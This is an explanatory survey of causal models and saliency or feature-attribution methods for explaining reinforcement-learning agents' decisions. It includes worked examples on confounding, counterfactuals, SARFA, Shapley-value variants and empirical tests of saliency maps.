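# Causal models and saliency maps as explanations of autonomous agents' decisions

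## What makes an explanation of an agent's decision causal?

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Examples include game-playing programs, self-driving cars and office delivery robots. People who use, supervise or debug an agent often want to know why it acted as it did. Researchers offer two main kinds of explanation. The first scores each part of the agent's input by how strongly it affected the output, and often presents the scores as a saliency map, which can be a picture or a list. The second uses a causal model, a description of what causes what, to work out what would have changed the agent's choice or its consequences.

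Most of this research describes the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a, s′), which is a number that scores the step. The policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent turns a state into an action. The best policy collects the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less by a discount factor γ. Nashed and Goldman (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, write the value of a state under that policy as

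V*(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V*(s′)]

The value of a state is the reward for the best next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows, averaged over the possible outcomes. A planner solves this equation from known probabilities and rewards. A reinforcement-learning agent usually starts without them and improves its policy by trial and error. That policy is often a neural network with no readable rule.

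A complete printout of a delivery robot's policy would leave most why-questions unanswered. It would list what the robot does in every state, but not what would have happened if the robot had done something else. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* that answering "why not?" questions requires that information. Plain why-questions usually contain an implicit "why not?" as well. Someone who asks why the robot slowed down may mean "rather than keep going", in which case the answer is that there was a box in the corridor. If they mean "rather than stop", the answer is that the box left a gap. Researchers call questions of the form "why A and not B?" contrastive, and they call B the foil.

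### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels by the information they require. Association, P(y | x), is the probability of y among cases where x is observed. Intervention, P(y | do(x)), is the probability of y when someone sets X to x from outside, overriding its usual causes. A counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′), is the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred.

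Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the upper two levels with a driving example. The question "If I brake hard, will I avoid an accident?" concerns an intervention. "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" is counterfactual, and they place explanation at that level.

The levels matter because information from a lower one doesn't, by itself, settle a question on a higher one. Two variables can be correlated when neither causes the other, and a cause can also be uncorrelated with its effect. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) gives an example of the second case, in which two fair coin flips each yield +1 or −1 and the outcome is their product. Neither coin alone is correlated with the outcome, although turning either one over always reverses it.

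Structural causal models (SCMs) are the standard tool for distinguishing the levels. An SCM consists of variables and equations that determine a variable's value from its direct causes. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) divides the variables in the usual way into endogenous variables, whose values come from equations inside the model, and exogenous variables, whose values come from outside it. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

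Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, compare the equals sign in these equations to assignment in a programming language. Each equation stands for a separate mechanism that one can change without changing the others, which makes interventions easy to represent. To compute the effect of do(X = x), one replaces the equation for X with X = x and solves the rest as before. An SCM therefore describes a probability distribution for every intervention, including no intervention at all, whereas an ordinary statistical model describes only one distribution. An MDP already contains an SCM in this sense, since its transitions and rewards are mechanisms that respond to whatever action they are given.

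### A delivery robot with a misleading log

Suppose an obstacle blocks the robot's corridor on 40% of trips. The robot drives fast with probability 0.9 if the way is clear and 0.2 if it is blocked. The probability of high battery drain is 0.3 on a fast, clear trip, 0.8 on a fast, blocked one, 0.1 on a slow, clear one and 0.6 on a slow, blocked one. Over 1,000 trips, the expected counts are these:

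| Corridor | Speed | Trips | Trips with high drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Fast | 540 | 162 |
| Clear | Slow | 60 | 6 |
| Blocked | Fast | 80 | 64 |
| Blocked | Slow | 320 | 192 |

Now suppose the operator's log records speed and battery but not obstacles. Of the 620 fast trips, 226 had high drain, so P(drain | fast) = 226/620 ≈ 0.36. Of the 380 slow trips, 198 had high drain, so P(drain | slow) = 198/380 ≈ 0.52, which makes driving slowly look bad for the battery.

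Slow driving lowers the chance of high drain by 0.2, whether or not the corridor has an obstacle. The log is misleading because the robot slows down mostly for obstacles, which drain a lot of battery at any speed. There was an obstacle on 84% of the slow trips and 13% of the fast ones. The obstacle is a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause (speed) and the supposed effect (drain).

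To find the effect of speed, suppose an engineer overrides the speed controller to make every trip fast. Obstacles still turn up on 40% of trips, because the override doesn't affect them. High drain then occurs with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.50. If the engineer makes every trip slow instead, the probability is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30. Driving fast therefore raises the risk of high drain by 20 percentage points, although it appeared from the log to lower the risk by about 16.

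The same reasoning works for any numbers. Write O for the obstacle, F for the speed and D for the drain, with arrows from O to F, from O to D and from F to D. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, derive the general formula by cutting the arrow into the variable that the intervention sets, here the one from O to F. Call the probabilities in the cut model Pₘ. By definition, P(d | do(f)) = Pₘ(d | f). Splitting by the state of the corridor gives

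Pₘ(d | f) = Σₒ Pₘ(d | f, o) Pₘ(o | f)

With the arrow cut, speed carries no information about obstacles, so Pₘ(o | f) = Pₘ(o). Two things also survive the cut unchanged. Obstacles are as common as before, so Pₘ(o) = P(o), and the battery responds to speed and obstacles as before, so Pₘ(d | f, o) = P(d | f, o). Substituting these gives the adjustment formula:

P(d | do(f)) = Σₒ P(d | f, o) P(o)

Every term on the right-hand side can be estimated from passive records, provided that they include the obstacles. The ordinary conditional probability P(d | f) is the same sum with P(o | f) in place of P(o), so the error in the naive comparison comes entirely from the weights. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) give both sums for an agent's reward when a hidden variable influences both the action and the reward. If a coin toss determined the speed,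 the two sets of weights would be equal and the naive comparison would be right, which is why experimenters randomise.

This problem is especially likely in an agent's own records, because a competent policy chooses its actions in response to conditions, so actions and conditions are correlated by design. An analyst who has data on everything the policy responded to avoids this problem, but if even one such variable is missing, the analyst may get the sign of an effect wrong, as in this example.

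The formula also depends on the arrows pointing the right way. Suppose the numbers in the table stay the same, but the obstacles are now people who step in front of the robot, and they do so more often because it is slow. The arrow then runs from speed to obstacle, and nothing in the model causes speed, so there is no confounding to remove. The unadjusted figures, 0.36 and 0.52, become the correct causal effects, and slow driving is bad for the battery. We could not tell which story is true from the log, even if it included obstacles. Pearl discusses a graph of the same shape as the original one, with an arrow between every pair of variables, and notes that its assumptions have no testable implications in observational data. To choose between the stories, we would have to know how obstacles come to be in the corridor, or run the experiment.

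### Would the battery have drained anyway?

Intervention probabilities describe what happens across many trips, but a request for an explanation is usually about a single trip. For example, if the robot drove fast down a blocked corridor and the drain was high, someone might ask whether the speed caused the high drain.

Even perfect experiments cannot determine exactly how likely it is that slowing down would have saved the battery on a particular trip, because nobody can rerun that trip at the other speed. Suppose chance enters as a single number U, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and drain is high whenever U is below the probability listed for that speed and corridor. High drain on a fast, blocked trip means that U was below 0.8. The same trip at the slow speed would have had high drain if U was below 0.6. The battery would therefore have drained anyway with probability 75% (0.6/0.8), and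 slowing down would have saved it with probability 25%. If chance instead works separately at the two speeds, with an independent draw for each, the fast trip is no evidence about the slow one, and the probability that slowing down would have saved the battery is 40%. Both versions match every observed and experimental probability in the example. Across all versions that match them, the answer ranges from 25% to 50%.

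A definite answer at the counterfactual level requires the full equations as well as the graph, as *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) stresses, and without the equations one can often only calculate a range. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) adds that many of the assumptions needed at the higher levels cannot be tested directly. Counterfactual questions are easier to answer for an agent that runs in a simulator, because the experimenter can often fix the random draws and replay the episode with one thing changed.

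Once the equations and background conditions are known, the simplest test of a cause is the but-for test from law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) formally defines X = x as a but-for cause of an event if both actually occurred and setting X to some other value x′ makes the event false. In the single-draw version of the robot example, high speed was a but-for cause of the drain if U was 0.7, but not if U was 0.5, because the battery would then have drained at either speed.

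The counterfactual test gives the wrong answer when a backup would have produced the same outcome. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the test even though it obviously broke the bottle. Robots often have such backups. For example, a planner brakes for a pedestrian, but a separate emergency system would have braked if the planner hadn't. Halpern and Pearl's longer definition of an actual cause handles these cases by holding certain other variables fixed while testing the suspected cause. What counts as a cause still depends on the chosen model. Halpern and Pearl regard this as an advantage, because people who disagree about a cause can then argue about which model describes the situation better.

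### Three things an explanation may describe

The question "Why did the robot slow down?" is ambiguous even when the foil is fixed. The answer may describe how the policy responds to its inputs, how the action affects the world, or what computation produced the choice. All three answers are causal, and each requires a different experiment.

We can learn how a policy responds to its inputs by changing them and observing the action. Nashed and Goldman build a graph for this purpose in which separate features of the state determine the state, and the state determines the action, while the policy stays constant. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) explains crashes in a similar way. It places a model of the whole system inside a causal model that can switch each input, such as an obstacle, on or off, and looks for a set of inputs that is enough to produce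 the same type of crash.

We can learn what an agent's actions do to the world by changing those actions. Madumal and colleagues model how a StarCraft II agent's actions affect the game's variables and, through them, the agent's rewards. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add random disturbances to a trained policy's actions while it runs, record the effect on total reward, and fit a small causal model to the results. They used this method to find biases and failure modes in policies for pendulum control and robot table tennis.

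To explain a planner's computation, Nashed and Goldman draw a second graph, in which rewards, transition probabilities and the values of later states are the causes and the chosen action is the effect. With this graph, one can test whether the robot would still have slowed down if collisions had carried a smaller penalty. The graph for state features can't be used for this because it holds the policy fixed. When the policy is a neural network, the computation runs through learned weights, so there is no ready-made list of causes to put in a graph. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) reviews the causal methods for sequential decisions and finds that they work at the level of the environment or the policy, without imposing causal structure on the concepts a network has learned.

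An explanation can be true of an agent's policy but false of the world in which the agent acts. The best-known example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). A network learns to drive by copying recordings of a human driver, and its camera image includes a dashboard light that turns on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light coincides with braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. "It brakes because the light is on" is then a correct explanation of the policy, since switching off the light in the image would stop the braking. As an explanation of the world, it reverses cause and effect, because the human driver braked for pedestrians and the braking turned on the light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as the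 hidden confounder, since it makes the driver brake, which turns on the light.

The dashboard is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same failure in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In Pong, the network with this extra input predicted held-out expert actions better but played worse. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game, in which a network given the car's recent path matched the recorded driving better than one without it but had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). So a policy can score well on recorded data while relying on the wrong thing, and an accurate report of what it relies on would let an engineer discover this.

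An explanation of the delivery robot's decision can be right about its computation but wrong about the world, or the reverse. If its planner learned about battery drain from the log without obstacles, it will calculate that driving fast saves power. "It drove fast to save the battery" will then describe the computation correctly, even though driving fast doesn't save power. If instead the rewards don't include battery use and the robot slows down only to avoid collisions, slowing down does save power, but that isn't why the robot did it. Citing the saving would be what Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, calls a justification, which shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it.

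Methods sometimes unintentionally mix causal claims about the policy with causal claims about the world. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) observes that many techniques for advising people what to change treat a model's inputs as causally independent, because the real causal structure is hard to know. This may be harmless for a question about the policy alone, since one can paint out the brake light and leave the brake on, but it is a problem for advice about what to do on an actual road, where braking turns on the light.

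### What people want from a why-question

The interest in causes and foils came largely from outside computer science. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and complained that most AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He found that people ask why one thing happened rather than another (the foil), and expect an explanation to select one or two causes from many. They also find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless it comes with a causal account of why it holds. This is a problem for any explanation that consists of correlations or probabilities.

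There is some direct evidence that people reason this way. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants judged whether one ball had caused a second ball to go through a gate or miss it. Eye-tracking showed them following the path that the second ball would have taken without the collision.

Halpern and Pearl supplied the other half, a way to compute with such counterfactuals. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, combined the two by adapting Halpern and Pearl's definitions to questions with a foil. He took the key condition from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who held that explaining why P rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. The explainer therefore doesn't need to list, or even know, the causes common to both sides. Miller's version also covers comparisons between two real events, such as why the robot slowed down today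 but not yesterday. Madumal and colleagues then applied Lipton's condition to reinforcement-learning agents.

The foil and the counterfactual are easy to confuse. The foil is an alternative outcome (the robot keeps going), while the counterfactual in a test of causation is an alternative cause (the corridor is clear). A good answer has to connect them. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot. Being hot explains why she didn't leave it shut, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since it is a reason to do either.

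Not everyone accepts that all explanation is contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben's view that traditional theories can already handle contrasts, which would make the contrastive turn interesting but unnecessary. Others hold that people sometimes ask a plain "why?" out of curiosity and want the whole chain of events. For someone building an explainable agent, the dispute matters mainly when the user doesn't state a foil, because the system must then guess one or give a much longer answer. When the user does state one, there is a strong case for using it. Miller imagines an image classifier that labels a picture as a crow. Highlighting the beak, feathers, wings and feet is a fair answer to "why a crow?", but it doesn't help someone who asked "why not a magpie?", because magpies have all of those too.

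## What do saliency maps and feature-importance scores show about an agent?

In Miller's crow example, the highlighted beak and feathers form a saliency map. Saliency maps are one kind of feature importance, a term for any method that scores each input feature for its part in an output. For an agent, that output may be its choice of action or its estimate of how much reward an action will bring, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s. The estimated value of the state itself is written V(s). The methods differ in how they change the input and in which output they measure, and these differences can lead two methods to rank the same features in opposite orders.

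### Gradients, blurs and masks

The gradient method relies on the fact that a smooth function is nearly linear close to any one point. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, approximate Q(s, a) near the current state as wᵀs + b, where

w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s

The vector w has one entry for each pixel, and a large entry means that a tiny change to that pixel would change Q a lot. A network with several outputs has a gradient for each, and the table of these gradients is called the Jacobian, so the maps are usually called Jacobian saliency maps. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) reports that such maps are hard to read. The gradient gives the direction of change that would raise the output fastest, and that change need not correspond to anything physical. An Atari screen altered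 in that direction tends to stop looking like a screen from the game.

Greydanus and colleagues blur one small area at a time instead. For the pixel at (i, j) in a frame I, they build

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here A is a blurred copy of the frame, M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades with distance, and ⊙ multiplies images pixel by pixel. A blur over the ball in Pong makes the ball's position uncertain, whereas a grey square would also add edges that were never there. They then run the agent's network on both frames and compare the logits u, the raw scores that the network converts into action probabilities:

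S(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

Replacing the logits in the same formula with V, the agent's estimate of its future reward, gives a second saliency map. To save computing time, only every fifth pixel in each direction is scored.

Iyer and colleagues prefer to remove whole objects, because people find it hard to interpret a cloud of pixels. Their program finds objects by comparing the screen with stored pictures, paints one object over with the background colour to get a new state sₒ, and computes

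w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

A positive score means that the object raises the expected reward, and a negative score means that it lowers it.

None of these formulas quite measures what made the agent choose as it did. Suppose the delivery robot from the previous section values driving slowly at 2, driving fast at 1 and stopping at 0, so it drives slowly. Without the obstacle in the corridor, driving fast would be worth 3 and the other values would stay the same. The robot also has a full battery, which adds 1 to the value of every action. For simplicity, suppose its logits equal these values.

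| Feature removed | Value of slow, fast, stop | Choice | Object-masking score | Logit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | Slow | – | – |
| Obstacle | 2, 3, 0 | Fast | 0 | 2 |
| Full battery | 1, 0, −1 | Slow | 1 | 1.5 |

Object masking gives the obstacle a score of zero, although the robot would have driven fast without it. It gives the battery a positive score, although the battery made no difference to the choice. The formula uses only the value of the chosen action, while the obstacle affects the value of the alternative. The logit formula gives the obstacle a positive score, but it scores the battery almost as highly because all three logits moved, even though the action probabilities stayed the same.

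Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a score called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to avoid such results. It first converts the values into relative preferences:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

where â is the chosen action. The drop in this number when a feature is removed, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), measures how specific the feature's effect is to the chosen action. SARFA then computes the same kind of preferences among the remaining actions only, and measures how much the removal rearranges them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This gives a second quantity, K = 1/(1 + D), which is close to 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

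S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

In the robot example, removing the obstacle lowers the preference for driving slowly from 0.67 to 0.26, so Δp is 0.41. With K at 0.85, the obstacle scores 0.55. The battery does not affect any preference, so it scores 0.

Puri and colleagues illustrate the two parts with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, trapping a rook and a queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so the earlier methods highlight it, while SARFA does not. The term K also suppresses a black pawn on c6, because removing that pawn improves a different move, bishop to b4, without affecting the one Stockfish played. Three strong players marked the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA agreed with them better than the two earlier methods did. A separate group of players solved more puzzles with SARFA's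 maps than with no map.

Leaving out the pawn makes sense if the question is "why b6?". But the pawn is part of the reason that b4 was a worse move than it might have been, so a player who asks "why b6 and not b4?" would want to know about it. SARFA has no input for the foil, b4, so it gives the same map for both questions, and that map cannot be right for both.

### Sharing credit between features

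Changing one feature at a time fails when features back each other up. If either of two sensors is enough to make a robot stop, removing one of them changes nothing, and both score zero. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by trying each feature in combination with every subset of the others. Write F for the set of n features and v(C) for the expected output when only the features in the subset C are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

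φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where the sum runs over all subsets C that leave out i. Equivalently, the features join one by one in a random order, and φᵢ is the average change in the output when i joins. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 members. Any two parties can pass a law and no party can do so alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, including the tiny one. The values always add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output. They are also the only way of dividing that difference that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, such as equal credit for features that contribute equally.

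An analyst still has to choose which output to divide among the features. Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour (the probability of its action), its outcomes (the reward it later collects) and its predictions of those outcomes. They argue that earlier applications of Shapley values to agents often confused these, and that none explained outcomes. The difference matters when an agent's predictions are wrong. If the delivery robot wrongly predicts that driving fast saves power, a clear corridor may raise its predicted reward but not its actual reward.

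Shapley values are also hard to compute, because the number of subsets doubles with each feature, and twenty features have about a million. For agents, each subset also requires an average over states. Estimating the values from random subsets would mean starting again for every state and every change of policy, so *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes training a model to predict them for all states.

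### Credit for a feature that the policy ignores

The definition of v(C) doesn't specify what values the features outside C should take. A network needs a value for every input, and how the missing values are chosen determines whether the result describes correlations or causes. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) show this with a very small example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*.

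Suppose a policy has two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and always outputs x₁. It ignores x₂, but x₂ happens always to equal x₁. The average output is 0.5. On the input (1, 1) the output is 1, so there is 0.5 of credit to share. With two features, the formula reduces to

φ₁ = ½ [v({x₁}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({x₁, x₂}) − v({x₂})]

and the same with the labels exchanged for φ₂.

Conditional Shapley values draw the missing features from their distribution given the known ones. If we know only that x₂ = 1, then x₁ must also be 1, so v({x₂}) = 1. Interventional Shapley values, which many papers call marginal, set the known features and draw the missing ones from their overall distribution, ignoring any link between known and missing features. Setting x₂ to 1 then doesn't change the distribution of x₁, so v({x₂}) = 0.5.

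*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) offers a third option. It fills in the missing features with the values they would take if someone set the known ones in the real world, which is the do-operation from the previous section. The result then depends on the causal graph, because setting x₂ to 1 makes x₁ equal 1 if x₂ causes x₁, but has no effect on x₁ if x₁ causes x₂.

| Version | v(∅) | v({x₁}) | v({x₂}) | v({x₁, x₂}) | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
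|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, x₁ causes x₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, x₂ causes x₁ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For example, suppose x₁ is the robot's obstacle detector, and the robot slows down whenever the detector reads 1. If x₂ is a warning lamp that the detector switches on, causal Shapley values give the lamp a value of zero. If x₂ instead records whether a door has swung open into the corridor, and the open door sets off the detector, the door gets half the credit. That seems reasonable, since opening the door would slow the robot down, even though the policy doesn't use the door reading. The conditional Shapley values are 0.25 for each feature in both cases, because the two causal structures produce identical data.

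Janzing and colleagues regard the interventional version as the right one. They distinguish the features of things in the real world from the numbers an algorithm receives as input. Only the numbers cause the output, and an experimenter can set them independently, so the interventional version requires no knowledge of the world's causal structure. SHAP is the most popular software for Shapley values. Its creators justified it with the conditional version but approximated that with the interventional one because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was better than the conditional version, and that attempts to improve the approximation made it worse.

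Heskes and colleagues object that interventional values leave out root causes. In their example, the season affects the temperature, which affects how many bicycles people rent. If a model uses only the temperature, its prediction for a 13-degree day has the same interventional explanation in autumn as in winter, although 13 degrees is cool for autumn and mild for winter. Interventional values include only each input's direct effect on the model's prediction, whereas causal Shapley values also include indirect effects that pass through other features.

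The interventional version also has a practical weakness, which *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes as an out-of-distribution problem. Computing v({x₂}) in the example requires running the policy on the input (0, 1), which never occurs. A second policy that outputs x₁ × x₂ behaves exactly like the first on every input that does occur, but its interventional values are 0.25 and 0.25 instead of 0.5 and 0. An engineer would want to know about this difference, because the two policies will act differently when the lamp breaks. But for someone who only wants to understand the robot's normal operation, the difference depends on behaviour they will never see. The conditional version avoids such inputs, but it requires a model of how the features are related. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the interventional version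 suits debugging and the conditional one suits questions about which features are predictive. However, researchers in risk management have argued against the interventional version, saying it gives implausibly large credit to highly correlated features.

Interventional Shapley values describe how a policy responds to its inputs, while causal Shapley values describe how changes in the world would affect its output through those inputs. When applied to the choice of action, neither measures what the action does to the world.

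### The robot arm and the lever

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compared two of these versions on a real robot. A small arm had to move a lever from a random starting angle to a random target angle. Its policy, a neural network trained in simulation, received eight numbers: three joint angles, how far the gripper was open, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It output four commands, one to move each joint and one to open or close the gripper.

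The researchers recorded 15 episodes and picked three moments to explain, in which the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever. They used KernelSHAP, a standard approximation of the interventional values, and causal SHAP, which follows Heskes and colleagues. Causal SHAP needs a causal ordering of the features, which they wrote by hand. The target angle came first, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the two distances, and then the lever's current angle.

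KernelSHAP generally gave more credit to the distances, and causal SHAP gave more to the joint angles. During the pull, the two distances accounted for more than half of all KernelSHAP credit for three of the four outputs. As with x₁ and x₂, the features overlap. The joint angles determine where the gripper is, so they already contain much of the information in the distances, and causal SHAP moves credit towards whichever feature comes earlier in the ordering. Remman and colleagues find the emphasis on joints sensible because the policy controls the joints.

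The researchers acknowledge flaws in the ordering. The target angle doesn't cause any of the other features, but the software required a place for it, so they put it first and expected the method to find no indirect effect. The scores seemed to confirm this. The ordering also implied that the joint angles influence the gripper opening, which isn't necessarily true. One causal SHAP result also looks wrong. At the moment of the grasp, the lever's current angle got the lowest score overall, although an arm can hardly grasp a lever without information about where it is. The researchers suspect that the method assigned some of the lever angle's importance to features higher in the ordering.

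Remman and colleagues conclude that causal knowledge can make explanations agree better with human intuition. However, they ran no user test, so the intuition was their own, and they didn't check either set of scores by altering a sensor reading and watching the arm. The study is good evidence that a causal ordering changes an explanation, but only weak evidence that it makes the explanation better.

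### Interventions on the wrong thing

Like causal models, some saliency maps and feature-importance scores describe the effects of interventions. Blurring, masking and interventional Shapley values all involve setting part of the input from outside and rerunning the network. A gradient is the limiting case of the same experiment for a very small change. Confounding is not a problem in these experiments, because the experimenter controls the whole input. Conditional Shapley values and attention maps are correlational. Attention maps display weights that the network computes while it processes an image, without changing anything.

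Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, draw a causal graph of an agent playing a video game. The game state determines the pixels, the pixels determine the network's outputs, and a long series of outputs makes up the agent's behaviour. Saliency methods usually alter the pixels without changing the game state, which is a problem because the resulting image may be one that no game state could produce, and the network's response to it may mean very little. People also want explanations in terms of balls, enemies and tunnels, but changing the pixels doesn't guarantee a change in any of these.

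Atrey and colleagues sort interventions into three classes by what they change:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Noise that fools the network but not a person |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Moving the player to a new position |

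A fat-hand intervention is meant to change one factor but also changes others that matter. Pixel methods mostly produce distortions, though masking an object can fall into the other classes. SARFA removes chess pieces, which changes the game state itself. Removing a piece can easily be fat-handed, because one piece may be involved in several threats at once.

Atrey and colleagues recommend testing a claim such as "the agent aims at tunnels" with semantics-preserving interventions. If the agent has learned the concept of a tunnel, moving the tunnel should move the saliency with it.

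### Forty-six claims and three tests

Atrey and colleagues first reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about agents' behaviour. These 11 contained 46 claims. In all 46, the researchers took a salient area to be something the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of the behaviour. Only 3 claims had further experimental support. For one, the researchers had run the game several more times, and for the other two they had altered the game, for example by adding a pellet next to Pac-Man's usual route. None of the 21 claims based on Jacobian maps had been tested, and some could not be, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

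They then tested three hypotheses of their own on agents trained to play Breakout and Amidar. They computed Jacobian, perturbation and object maps, and used ToyBox, a version of the Atari games in which an experimenter can set the game state directly.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall so the ball can bounce along the top. The tunnel is frequently salient, which led to the popular belief that agents learn to aim at it. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency on the tunnel weakened if it moved left and strengthened if it moved right. Because the paddle had been on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern didn't return. Mirroring the scene didn't preserve the pattern either. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily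 on the tunnel's location.

Amidar resembles Pac-Man, and its agent's maps often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player, possibly because the agent used the score as a guide to where it was on its route. To test this, the researchers changed the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero at intervals, replaced it with a random number at intervals, fixed it for the whole game, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes reduced the agent's total reward, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. For object maps, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were weak, ranging from 0.041 to 0.274 across the four changes. Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of these correlations were statistically insignificant, but in their table of results only the 0.041 for the fixed score is insignificant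 (p = 0.20).

The third hypothesis was that nearby enemies in Amidar are more salient because the agent has learned to identify and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, saliency in the object maps had no consistent relationship with the enemies' distance. When the researchers moved the enemies closer and farther away, the effect on saliency was close to zero for all five enemies. The perturbation maps show more clearly why this intervention was necessary. In recorded play, nearer enemies were slightly more salient in these maps, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, but the pattern disappeared for four of the five when the researchers moved them.

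Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory tools that can suggest hypotheses but not establish them. The Breakout and enemy-distance tests support this well. The score test is more favourable to saliency maps than Atrey and colleagues allow, since the maps marked the score as important and altering it did hurt the agent's performance. However, the maps did not predict how much each alteration would hurt performance.

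### The case for saliency

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the "exploratory" verdict contentious. They argue that the tests don't work for recurrent agents, which carry a memory from frame to frame. Atrey and colleagues concede that repeated interventions would suit such agents poorly. Shi and colleagues also object that the tests compare a map with human expectations, when its purpose is to find what the model relies on. A map that highlights tunnels only on the right is accurate if the network responds to those and not to tunnels on the left.

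I think this second objection is correct about maps, but it doesn't justify the claims people based on them. The claim "the agent aims at tunnels" uses human concepts and implies that the side of the screen shouldn't matter much.

Saliency maps have also often suggested ideas that people would have been unlikely to get from watching the agent play. Greydanus and colleagues had a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent with a shot it couldn't return, and at first they believed that the agent lured the opponent out of position. The maps highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball, which suggested that the agent was repeating a fixed routine against a predictable opponent. That was one of the 46 claims without a follow-up experiment, though one would be easy to design. In another test, they trained some agents to depend on "hint" pixels at the edge of the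 screen, and the maps highlighted those pixels in all three games.

### Checking the maps themselves

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a simple test that replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, either all at once or one layer at a time, and computes the map again. For a linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. If a method produces much the same map for a trained network and a random one, the map can't be showing what the network learned. Some popular methods were insensitive to the randomisation.

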